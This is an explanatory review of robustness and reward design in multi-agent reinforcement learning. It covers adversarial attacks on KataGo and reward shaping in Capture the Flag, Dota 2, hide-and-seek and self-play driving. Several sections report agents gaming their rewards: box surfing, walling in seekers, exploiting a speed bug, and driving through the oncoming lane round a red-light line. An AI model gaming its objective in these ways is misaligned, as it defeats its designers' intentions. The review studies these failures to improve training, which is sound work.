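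Treating the 4% result as proof of safety would also be risky. The new adversary had stopped improving when the researchers ended its training, but Wang's original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary's results show the victim still has weaknesses at 65,536 visits.

The researchers propose judging this kind of robustness by how quickly extra search improves the victim's results against an adversary. The baseline is how quickly the same victim improves against a copy of itself that uses a fixed number of visits. Every defended victim fell short of this baseline, needing more extra search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat its own copy.

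### Local judgement or too little variety

KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Such a network might judge whether a group is safe by passing counts of liberties from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, those counts could travel all the way round and be counted again. Wu favoured this explanation in a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, and estimated that this simple method would be right in more than 99.9% of cases. Training would then put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. Wu was over 70% confident that the main cause was this local processing combined with a shortage of examples.

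Tseng and colleagues tested the part about local processing by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which can combine information from anywhere on the board at every layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. With 65,536 visits, it reached ninth place on a public Go server and won two of three games against professionals.

Wang's adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without any further training. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary's total training, including the work by Wang's team, took more than four times as much compute as the transformer's. But the experiment was designed to test whether the weakness would disappear, and the weakness remained.

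In one position on an 11-by-11 board, the error depended on White's group forming a ring. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of victory. When the researchers changed a single stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%. With the ring intact, the transformer needed about 2,048 visits to evaluate White as losing.

The transformer result is strong evidence that the weakness can occur without convolutional layers. It does not rule out every explanation based on network design, since a much deeper transformer might be more robust. The researchers doubt that a slightly deeper one would be, because their transformer was also vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards, where information has less distance to travel.

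The researchers think self-play is a likely cause. An agent that only plays opponents with its own strength and reasoning may leave parts of the game unexplored. For example, if both copies consider rings safe, neither has much reason to attack one, so neither discovers the danger. The transformer became vulnerable to Wang's adversary early in training, and this vulnerability showed no sign of falling as further self-play made it better at Go.

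This explanation rests mainly on ruling out the alternative. The vulnerable programs all use both self-play training and deep neural networks, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. A direct test would be to train similar networks with and without varied opponents, then attack both.

The transformer experiment does not refute the second half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of examples, which also fits well with the self-play account. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that ring positions can differ in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside, the liberties of every group involved and many other ways. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of those. It rarely produces rings, so the network has little chance to learn how these differences affect the result.

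### Nine adversaries from one family

Over nine rounds, the victim practised against nine adversaries until it could beat them, and still lost to new ones. This is weak evidence against training with varied opponents, because the adversaries had much in common. Each began as a copy of the one before, and the first was a copy of Wang's. All used the same small network design and learning method, and those from the fifth to the eighth round trained only against victims that used very little search.

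Tseng and colleagues never restarted their series, whereas the opponents in *Laser Tag* had separate random starting points and AlphaStar's main exploiters kept returning to the imitation network. Adversary training seems to depend heavily on where it begins. Training that started from an early version of Wang's adversary led once to the gift attack and once to an unusual type of ring.

Even this narrow series gave some protection against an unfamiliar adversary. The cyclic adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won only 5% against the final victim, which had never trained against it. The ninth adversary won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, even though it had trained only against the victims in this series. The final victim therefore seems to have learned something from playing a series of adversaries that KataGo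 did not learn from prepared positions.

Resistance to that unfamiliar adversary grew over the first four rounds and then levelled off. Training against more opponents from the same family apparently added little after that, as one would expect if the opponents were too similar.

Besides seeing too little variety in training, the victim generalises poorly. Amateurs can learn the idea behind the cyclic attack and apply it to rings they have never seen, but the victim failed to transfer its defence between positions that look almost the same to a person. If a network must be trained on every variation, even a large and diverse population could leave gaps, because there are so many possible ring positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore call for both more diverse training and defences that generalise better from the attacks used in training.

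### The cost of finding attacks

Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days needed to train the victim to resist them. The adversary had to discover a new way to win, while the victim only had to learn a reply to an existing opponent.

This ratio can make defence look easier than it is, because a defender who wants to prepare for unknown attacks must first find them, and so needs compute for both attack and defence. The attacker needs only one attack that works, and even the ninth adversary, including all its predecessors, took about a quarter as much compute to train as its victim.

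The ratio also depends on how efficiently the researchers worked. They estimate that they could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by starting with a victim that searched less, which would have lowered the ratio to about 17 to 1.

Training varied adversaries would take more compute. Wang's team used 2,223 GPU-days to train its adversary from scratch. At that rate, 80 independent adversaries, the size of the largest population in *Laser Tag*, would take about 178,000 GPU-days, roughly eight times as many as the 2022 KataGo network took to train. Sharing one network among several adversaries or finding a faster attack could reduce the total. Tseng and colleagues recommend work on faster attacks because attacks used so much of the compute for their own defence.

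They also suggest PSRO, which could look for new strategies automatically, and the equilibrium-seeking method behind DeepNash, a program for Stratego. They didn't try either method in Go or build a league. A league of ordinary strong players might not help much, because those players could all avoid rings for the same reason KataGo does. The league would probably need exploiters with different starting points.

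Another suggestion is to let the victim keep learning after release. Training a victim to resist a known attack took 8 to 85 GPU-days per round, so a program that detected repeated losses might fix the weakness before an adversary could exploit it for long. The experiments did not test this because all the victims were frozen.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to train since Tseng and colleagues attacked its May 2024 network. By July 2026, its website listed more than 95 million training games, and its strongest rated network was a larger convolutional model added in April. KataGo added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026, according to its release notes, and the first major transformer networks followed around the start of August. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights.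 This improvement would help against ring attacks if it extends to them, but the company does not mention any test against adversaries.

The year's best-known human victory over KataGo also reveals little about these weaknesses. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin had studied the program for months and won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding aggressive fights. He remarked that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when behind. Self-play may encourage this caution, because a gamble that depends on a human mistake is less likely to succeed against a copy of the program.

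Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, described something closer to the cyclic attack in a livestream that August. He claimed that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be terrible players and making messy moves that get the program to follow along, even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He said people learned the approach from weak programs trained to beat strong ones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report doesn't specify a network or a number of visits, so it can't establish whether KataGo's newest models are vulnerable.

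KataGo's published ratings cannot answer this question either. They come from about two million games between KataGo networks, and according to the website, they may be somewhat inflated because the networks play only one another. Networks that share a blind spot would rarely expose it in those games.

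## Capture the Flag, Dota 2 and hide-and-seek: where the reward came from

A program that learns Go only from wins and losses gets one result per game, or about every 150 moves. In the video game Dota 2, it would get one about every 20,000 steps, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The result still defines success, but it gives little indication of which steps helped.

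Designers can add shaped rewards for useful intermediate events, but then someone has to decide what each event is worth. DeepMind evolved these values across a population of agents for Capture the Flag, while OpenAI's staff set them by hand for Dota 2. OpenAI's hide-and-seek project needed almost no shaping, because agents receive a simple reward at every step once the search begins.

### Capture the Flag: rewards that evolve

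In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by taking the other team's flag and carrying it home while their own flag is safe at base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. Each agent sees only its own view of the game and makes 4,500 decisions per match.

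The game registers 13 kinds of event and awards points for some of them. The researchers kept the list of events but gave each agent its own weights. They fixed only whether each event counted for or against the agent, and drew the starting size of each weight at random between 0.1 and 10. The table shows some of the events.

| Event | Quake's default points | Sign of the evolved weight |
|---|---|---|
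| Agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| Agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | 2 | + |
| Agent picks up the flag | 1 | + |
| Opponents capture the flag | 0 | − |
| An opponent tags the agent | 0 | − |

Training then happens at two levels. Let w be an agent's table of weights and γ a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

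inner objective = expected sum over all steps t of γᵗ × w(event at step t)

outer objective = probability that the agent's team wins

Reinforcement learning trains the agent's network to maximise the inner objective under the current reward weights. Evolution changes those weights, and training settings such as the learning rate, to raise the outer objective.

The two levels also have different time horizons. At the inner level, γ is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away, or about seven seconds, counts for only 37% of its value. At the start of a match, the final result counts for practically nothing. The outer objective has no discount, so selection can favour a weight whose benefits appear only minutes later.

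The evolutionary part is population-based training, a method that *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes as a cycle of training, copying and random change. In Capture the Flag it works as follows:

1. Thirty agents train in parallel, with teammates and opponents drawn mostly from agents of similar strength.
2. At intervals, the program compares an agent with another member of the population and estimates from their Elo ratings which would win.
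3. If the estimate crosses a threshold, which the paper sets at a 70% chance of winning, the losing agent copies the better one's network, reward weights and training settings.
4. Each copied weight or setting has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change again, so that learning can catch up.

Because the changes are proportional, a weight can't switch from reward to penalty. Doubling a weight takes four 20% increases, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Evolution also can't add a fourteenth event, so it searches only among rewards based on the thirteen events the researchers listed.

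Early in training, agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled.

Population-based training is greedy because it copies whichever agent is currently ahead. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this can hurt later performance, for example by lowering the learning rate too soon. The same could happen with reward weights if one that brings quick wins displaces one that would have led to better play. Jaderberg's group acknowledges both the greediness and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse.

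### What evolution added

Agents trained by self-play on wins and losses alone learned nothing. Agents trained by self-play with Quake's default points did learn, but their ratings levelled off below those of strong human players.

In a test without opponents, two copies of an agent had to fetch as many flags as they could on unfamiliar maps. The test separates the effect of the evolved rewards from the effects of other parts of the method.

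| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, Quake's points | 9 |
| Population, Quake's points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, improved network | 37 |

The population that scored 14 and the one that scored 23 differ only in the source of the reward. The gain from 9 to 14 may have come from varied partners, tuned training settings, or both, since the population introduced them together. The improved network, which processes the game at two speeds and has an added memory, added more flags than the evolved rewards did.

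This test measures how well agents navigate and cooperate, not how well they handle opponents. It also compares evolution with a scoring system meant for human players. Spending weeks adjusting those points for training might have closed some of the gap.

The full agents then played with and against 40 people who had experience of first-person games. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than a pair of people. The agents took 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag after an opponent appeared, compared with 559 for people, and they aimed more accurately. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to roughly human levels, the agents still won more often than people did.

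Jaderberg's group also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in the agents. The testers could talk to each other and played repeatedly against the same pair of agents on one complex map, which the agents had not seen in training. After six hours the testers won consistently, having mapped the agents' usual routes and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice.

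Training against a varied population therefore did not make the agents unpredictable. Changing the map protected them by making their habits harder to study. There were only two testers, their time was limited, and nobody trained a new adversary against these agents.

The method required many practice games. Each of the thirty agents trained for two billion steps, or about 450,000 matches, for a total of 60 billion steps. This was less wasteful than training a population of opponents only for practice, because every agent was also a candidate for the final team.

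### Dota 2: rewards written by people

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building called the Ancient in the other team's base. Heroes collect gold and experience, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps continually march along three lanes between the bases. Berner's group trained a program, OpenAI Five, to play a restricted version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

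The team wrote its reward function at the start of the project, relying on its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. These are some of the terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero |
| Dying | −1 | the hero |
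| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero |
| Spending one second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | the hero |

Kills bring gold and experience, which the function rewards separately, so the designers subtracted 0.6 for each kill to keep the total reward from becoming too large.

One of three further rules that adjust these numbers reduces rewards as the game goes on. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and so collect more rewards near the end, which would focus training on the late game at the expense of the opening. The program therefore multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Destroying a barracks after 30 minutes earns each hero 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3.

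The program also subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. This keeps the training game zero-sum, unlike the shaped reward in *Street Fighter II*.

Finally, a setting called team spirit, τ, controls how far heroes share their rewards:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

In Dota 2, OpenAI Five used a "team spirit" setting to control how much the heroes shared rewards. At 0, each hero receives only the reward it earns itself, and at 1, all five receive the same amount. Training starts with a low value so that each hero gets a clear signal about its own fighting, then raises it to encourage teamwork.

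The lane penalty shows how hard it is to predict the effects of a shaped reward. At one stage, all five heroes stayed in one lane and fought whoever came along. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The researchers then assigned heroes to lanes and penalised them for leaving. A later experiment found that this change had made little difference, so the agents might have solved the problem without it.

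Another accident showed that the shaped reward differed from the chance of winning. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned values to zero, and the altered program won about 55% of games against the original. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because the change barely affected the shaped reward.

Shaping still helped in Dota 2. In a small experiment, an agent rewarded only for the result learned far more slowly than one with the full reward function, but it did learn, and it consistently beat a hand-written bot. In Capture the Flag, by contrast, agents learned nothing from results alone. The reward horizon in the Dota 2 experiment was about an hour, long enough to cover a typical game, while in Capture the Flag it was only seconds. The short horizon may explain much of the failure. In Generals.io, an agent became superhuman with a reward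 only for winning, which also suggests that shaping sometimes speeds up learning without being necessary for it.

### The public matches

OpenAI Five used self-play without a league. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Past versions that it beat became less likely to appear again. Training also varied the heroes, their starting strength and their equipment, so the agent faced many situations even though every opponent came from the same training run.

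By April 2019, the network updates had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations per second for a day. The figure excludes the computation used to play the games, and the updates accounted for only about 30% of spending on the training run. A second run, started from scratch with the final design, used 150 petaflop/s-days and beat the original program in more than 98% of games. Much of the original computation therefore went into developing the program as the game and the network changed.

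On 13 April, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI already had reason to doubt that beating experts proved a program robust. At a public event in 2017, attendees played over 1,000 games against its earlier one-against-one bot and, according to OpenAI, found three kinds of exploit, including luring dozens of creeps into chasing the player. OpenAI therefore opened the new program to the public for four days, partly to find out whether clever strategies could beat it too.

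OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing. Excluding those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

Most of the 29 teams that beat OpenAI Five did so only once. But Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. According to ONE Esports, the team with ten wins got them in succession by following a consistent plan. The players spread out across the lanes, avoided group fights and attacked buildings. They killed the bot's approaching creeps early, because buildings are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby. They used invisibility to escape, and bought equipment for destroying the Ancient quickly once it was exposed.

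GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. The program's ten straight defeats don't contradict this, since the winning plan took skill and coordination. Brockman also said that some weaknesses came from scripted parts of the program, which more training would not fix, but that the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

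The reward may also have contributed. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced its style. An agent that favors group battles also gets little practice against teams that avoid them when it trains against copies of itself. The public matches can't separate these two causes, and more varied opponents would address only the lack of practice.

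### Hide-and-seek: simple rules and simulated physics

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used a much simpler reward. One to three hiders and as many seekers move around a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. They can push objects and lock them in place. At each step, every hider receives 1 point if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. During the first 40% of each game the seekers cannot move and nobody scores.

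Nothing in this reward mentions boxes or ramps. The agents learned to use them through self-play, in six stages:

1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built forts by moving boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the forts.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before the search began.
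5. By 380 million games, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing on top and "surfing" the box to the fort.
6. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

The agents achieved this result without a population or evolved rewards, but they needed varied surroundings. With no walls and with fixed boxes and starting positions, they got only as far as the second stage. With the standard settings, they took 34 hours to reach the fourth stage.

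Surfing works because the simulation lets an agent move by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent holds the box it is standing on, the box moves too. The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps away.

Packt Hub lists other faults that the agents found in the simulation. Hiders used the way objects collide to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers discovered that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

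Baker's group penalised agents 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. In a simpler version of the game, agents also lost points for taking objects outside. These penalties are a different kind of shaped reward, added to rule out unwanted ways of winning rather than to speed up learning.

A variant in which hiders protected food shows the limits of such repairs. Seekers earned points for collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were frozen at the start, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

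The original rules penalised hiders for going near the walls after the preparation phase. Removing that penalty made the trap appear in half the training time. Applying it throughout the game doubled the time, but the hiders still trapped the seekers, pushing them with a box without leaving the centre. None of the three versions produced the intended fort.

### What selection cannot correct

Capture the Flag shows that a population can find useful shaping terms when people supply an outer score. Agents whose weights on those terms lead to more wins replace the others. But the outer score is the only basis for comparing agents, so an agent that wins through a bug will spread if it wins more often than one that plays as its designers hoped.

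The Capture the Flag agents may have done that. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the agents found a bug that gave a player a burst of speed when a teammate shot them in the back. A designer who wants only wins might accept this, while one who wants agents that people enjoy playing with might not, and the outer objective does not distinguish between these two aims.

The museum's rock-paper-scissors robot is a clearer example of failure. Suppose the museum evolved the robot's reward, with weights for speed, hand position and reading the visitor's fingers, and used the robot's win rate as the outer score. Throwing late wins every time, so evolution would favour whichever weights taught the robot to do so most quickly. Evolving the outer score too would leave the same problem, because the program would need another score to choose between the candidates.

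Baker's group did not vary the strength of the competition, so their results can't show whether agents find loopholes sooner against stronger opponents, as is often suggested. The idea is plausible, since a strong opponent blocks the ordinary ways of winning and leaves the unusual ones. Seekers started surfing only after hiders had locked the ramps away, but surfing took about 270 million more games to appear. A test would train similar seekers against weaker and stronger hiders and record when each group first exploited the physics.

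Competition can also close a loophole. Hiders learned to stop seekers from surfing without any change to the rules, because they lost points when seekers surfed and had a way to prevent it. In the food game, the trapped seekers had an equally strong reason to escape but could not move until it was too late. When a trick defeats the designers' intentions but harms no player, no player has a reason to resist it.

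The best reply to this argument is that many tasks have an outer score that is easy to state or check. In most games the rules define a win, and shaped rewards can be imperfect as long as selection depends on the final result. Evolution may correct a designer's poor guess about the value of a flag or a tag. For such tasks, automated search removes much of the work of specifying rewards.

This reply holds when the score covers everything people want from the result and the program measures it under the conditions that matter. Both requirements can fail in small ways. For example, a test for a sorting program that checks only whether the output is in order would pass an empty list. Also checking that every original item is still there closes the gap. The Go adversary that dragged out its training games to reach the move limit exploited a similar gap.

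The reply is weaker when people can recognise a bad result but can't describe a good one in advance. Baker and colleagues could see at once that they had not intended the seekers to be trapped, but changing the penalties did not produce the fort they wanted. A person who inspects the trained agents can catch such failures, but that person's judgement then becomes part of the outer score, and someone has to provide it after each round of training.

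### Language models that write reward functions

Recent systems have a language model write the reward function as code, which lets them search a wider range of rewards. The model can introduce a new term or formula, whereas evolution in Capture the Flag could only adjust 13 existing weights.

*EvoNav* (2026) does this for robot navigation. The language model starts with a description of the task, including the metrics and constraints, and a simple reward adapted from an earlier system. It proposes several reward functions in Python, each of which turns the current state into a number. The program evaluates the candidates and selects among them, and in later stages it trains robots with them. The model then receives each candidate's results on several metrics and edits the code to address particular weaknesses.

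The people who specified the task chose the metrics that supply the outer score. Suppose these metrics are arrival times and collisions for a robot crossing a busy station. The language model might add a penalty for passing too close to people, because that reduces collisions. But if passengers also dislike a robot that follows closely behind them without touching anyone, no metric records it, and a reward that encourages following could still score highest. Unlike random changes to weights, the model might anticipate this problem from its general knowledge, but selection would not favour its solution.

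*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar earlier system, REvolve. REvolve keeps several separate populations of reward functions, uses a language model to produce variations and evaluates them by the outcome of training. The 2026 study applies the same process to agents' learning rules instead of their rewards. In both cases, people still have to choose which training outcomes count as better.

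Evolutionary search may not be the most efficient way to design rewards with a language model. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that drawing independent answers from a model can often match evolutionary search while processing far less text. An evolutionary run can require tens of thousands of calls to the model. The finding concerns such searches in general, whereas testing a reward function properly also requires training an agent with it. If each training run takes much more compute than writing the code, a method that needs fewer candidates could still use less compute overall, even if it processes more text per candidate.

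## Driving: self-play among drivers with different rewards

Driving has no equivalent of a win, only trips that are more or less quick and safe. Designers therefore have to write the reward term by term, deciding how much to give for an arrival and how much to subtract for a collision or running a red light. Any behavior they leave out can go wrong. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

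Everyone at a junction wants to avoid a crash, so other drivers are not opponents either. It is more useful to ask how the policy copes with drivers unlike those it trained with than how exploitable it is.

### One network for all the traffic

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any human driving data. A single neural network controls every moving road user, from pedestrians to large trucks, with up to 150 of them in each simulated world. At the start of an episode, the program draws random reward weights for each road user and gives them to the network as extra inputs. These are some of the terms, with speed in metres per second:

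| Event | Reward | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 | fixed |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Each comfort limit exceeded, per step | −weight | 0 to 0.1 |

Other terms reward forward progress and keeping to the lane, and penalise reversing. A driver with high weights is cautious, while one with a red-light weight near zero will run red lights to save time. The network receives the weights of the driver it controls but not those of the others, so it has to handle traffic with unknown priorities.

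The traffic is therefore a population of different drivers that takes little extra computation to train. In *Laser Tag*, each of the 80 opponents had its own network and needed a full share of training. In Gigaflow, a new driving style is just a different set of input numbers, and the experience of nearly every road user trains the same network. After training, the designers can select a careful driver by setting those numbers, without further training. But as with NeuPL, all the drivers may share the network's mistakes.

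Cusumano-Towner's team also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% of agents occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The team left these agents' experience out of the training data, so the network learned to deal with erratic drivers without learning to drive like them.

Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight GPUs. The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000. Some skills appeared only after long training. In a test where several highway lanes narrowed to one, vehicles in the far lane still merged unreliably after 10 billion training steps, but all of them succeeded after 100 billion.

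The $8,000 does not include the earlier development work. Crashes became so rare that simulator bugs caused a large share of those that remained, so the team trained many policies, watched videos of their collisions, fixed the bugs and trained again.

### Who was in the test traffic

The team tested one policy on three public benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without further training on them. Unlike the other two, Waymax has no overall score, so the team devised one from the distance driven and the share of scenarios in which the car neither collided nor left the road. All three scores have a maximum of 100.

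| Benchmark | Other vehicles | Gigaflow | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (three sets of routes) | follow hand-written rules, with staged hazards | 93, 99, 92 | 90, 94, 83 |
| nuPlan | follow lane centres at speeds set by a formula | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | follow recorded human paths at speeds set by a formula | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from recordings of real traffic, but no human driver reacted to the policy in any of these tests. The traffic was still unfamiliar, since the policy had trained only with copies of itself. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged that it could have avoided five of them. Most of the others happened because a car controlled by a formula swerved into the policy's car or because the scene began with a collision already under way.

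In a different test, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road as an incident. All 50 vehicles in each world were copies of the policy, with their weights set for caution. The team also reduced the random noise in the simulation, let the vehicles make decisions more often and made each one treat vehicles as slightly larger than they were.

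Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But those drivers share the road with strangers, some of them drunk or distracted. The 17.5 years show that traffic made up entirely of careful copies of the policy almost never crashes. The benchmark results are better evidence of how the policy handles other kinds of driver.

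### The attempt to reproduce it in Tartu

In August 2026, three researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia published an attempt to build a similar system. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, kept the random reward weights and the shared network but changed much else:

- They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, because they hope to drive a real car there. Gigaflow used variants of eight synthetic maps from CARLA.
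- Pedestrians followed fixed paths instead of learning.
- Each vehicle responded slightly differently to steering and acceleration, and the network could not see by how much. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA.
- They trained two networks, one of a type called Deep Sets that resembles Gigaflow's and one transformer. Each had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's six million.

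Each network trained for 8 to 10 days on a single GPU. In that time, the Deep Sets network gathered 630 years of driving experience, while the slower transformer gathered 57 years.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes, driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
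| Waymax, scenarios with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |
| Waymax, overall score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The transformer lost points mainly by taking wrong turns, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules. Crashes explain little of its low score, since it hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did.

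Some of the rule-breaking follows directly from the reward. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers treated all of them as yield signs and gave no penalty for driving past. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped to yield, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

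### How to pass a red light without crossing the line

The researchers also inspected 110 red-light violations by the transformer. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The Tartu reward does not penalise this, but CARLA counts it as a violation unless the car is fully inside the junction. The other 16%, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the car drove round the end of the line through the oncoming lane.

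Three terms of the reward function show why this can increase the reward. The angle α is the difference between the car's direction and the lane's, and each step lasts a tenth of a second.

crossing a red stop line = −C_red, where C_red is at most 1

reaching a waypoint = 0.25

direction of travel, at every step = C_align × [min(cos α, 0) + 0.0025 × (1 − |α| ÷ 90°)], where C_align is at most 0.025

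For a car that drives straight down the oncoming lane, α is 180° and its cosine is −1. With C_align at its maximum, the car loses about 0.025 in reward per step, or 0.25 per second.

Waiting carries no penalty, but it delays every later reward, and reinforcement learning discounts delayed rewards. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, and a car has eight waypoints ahead at five-second intervals, the first just beyond the light. Together the waypoints are worth 0.62 if the car can go now and 0.23 if it must wait ten seconds, the longest a light stays in one state during training.

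| Choice at the red light | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cross the line | 1 |
| Wait ten seconds | 0.39 |
| Wait five seconds | 0.25 |
| Spend one second in the oncoming lane | 0.25 |

In this example, the detour is better than any wait longer than five seconds. The penalty for the detour is much smaller for drivers with a low C_align. Half of the drivers in training have a C_align below 0.0025, so their penalty for a second in the oncoming lane is at most 0.025, which is less than the penalty for a one-second wait.

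Sisask and colleagues set all the penalties to their maximum for the tests, so the detour was penalized as heavily as possible, but the policy still took it. The same network had learned to control every driver, so a habit that earned careless drivers more reward may have carried over to careful ones.

More varied traffic would not close this gap, because the line ends in the same place for every driver. As in Capture the Flag, changing the weights on a list of events cannot add a missing event to the list. The researchers propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction on a red light, whichever lane the car came from.

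### Which rules the drivers picked up

Random reward weights are meant to produce varied driving, but a network could in principle learn to drive the same way regardless of them. The Tartu group checked this using the last tenth of the transformer's training run. Pairs of drivers whose collision weights were both below 0.1 were 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. About half of all collisions involved at least one such driver, although only 19% of pairs would include one by chance. Drivers whose reward favoured a position slightly left or right of the lane centre did drive there.

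The drivers varied less than the range of weights suggests. Those with an off-road weight near zero left the road more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference. The check shows that the random weights created different drivers, but it did not include a policy trained with fixed weights, so it does not show how much those drivers improved the policy.

The researchers then placed the transformer in situations on the Tartu map to see which traffic rules it had learned without a specific reward.

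**Turning lanes.** In 128 scenarios the car started in the wrong lane for its turn. It changed lanes in time in all but one, though before left turns it often waited until the last few seconds.

In 63 scenarios, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although the law required the other car to. Hiding the stop line from the network changed who gave way in only one scenario, so the cars had apparently learned to settle who goes first without using the line.

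At crosswalks, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and cut across in front of them in 15%.

Self-play gave these drivers an incentive to avoid collisions but none to respect right of way. When both cars at a junction run the same network, any habit that prevents a crash works equally well. A human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait, but the reward does not include this convention.

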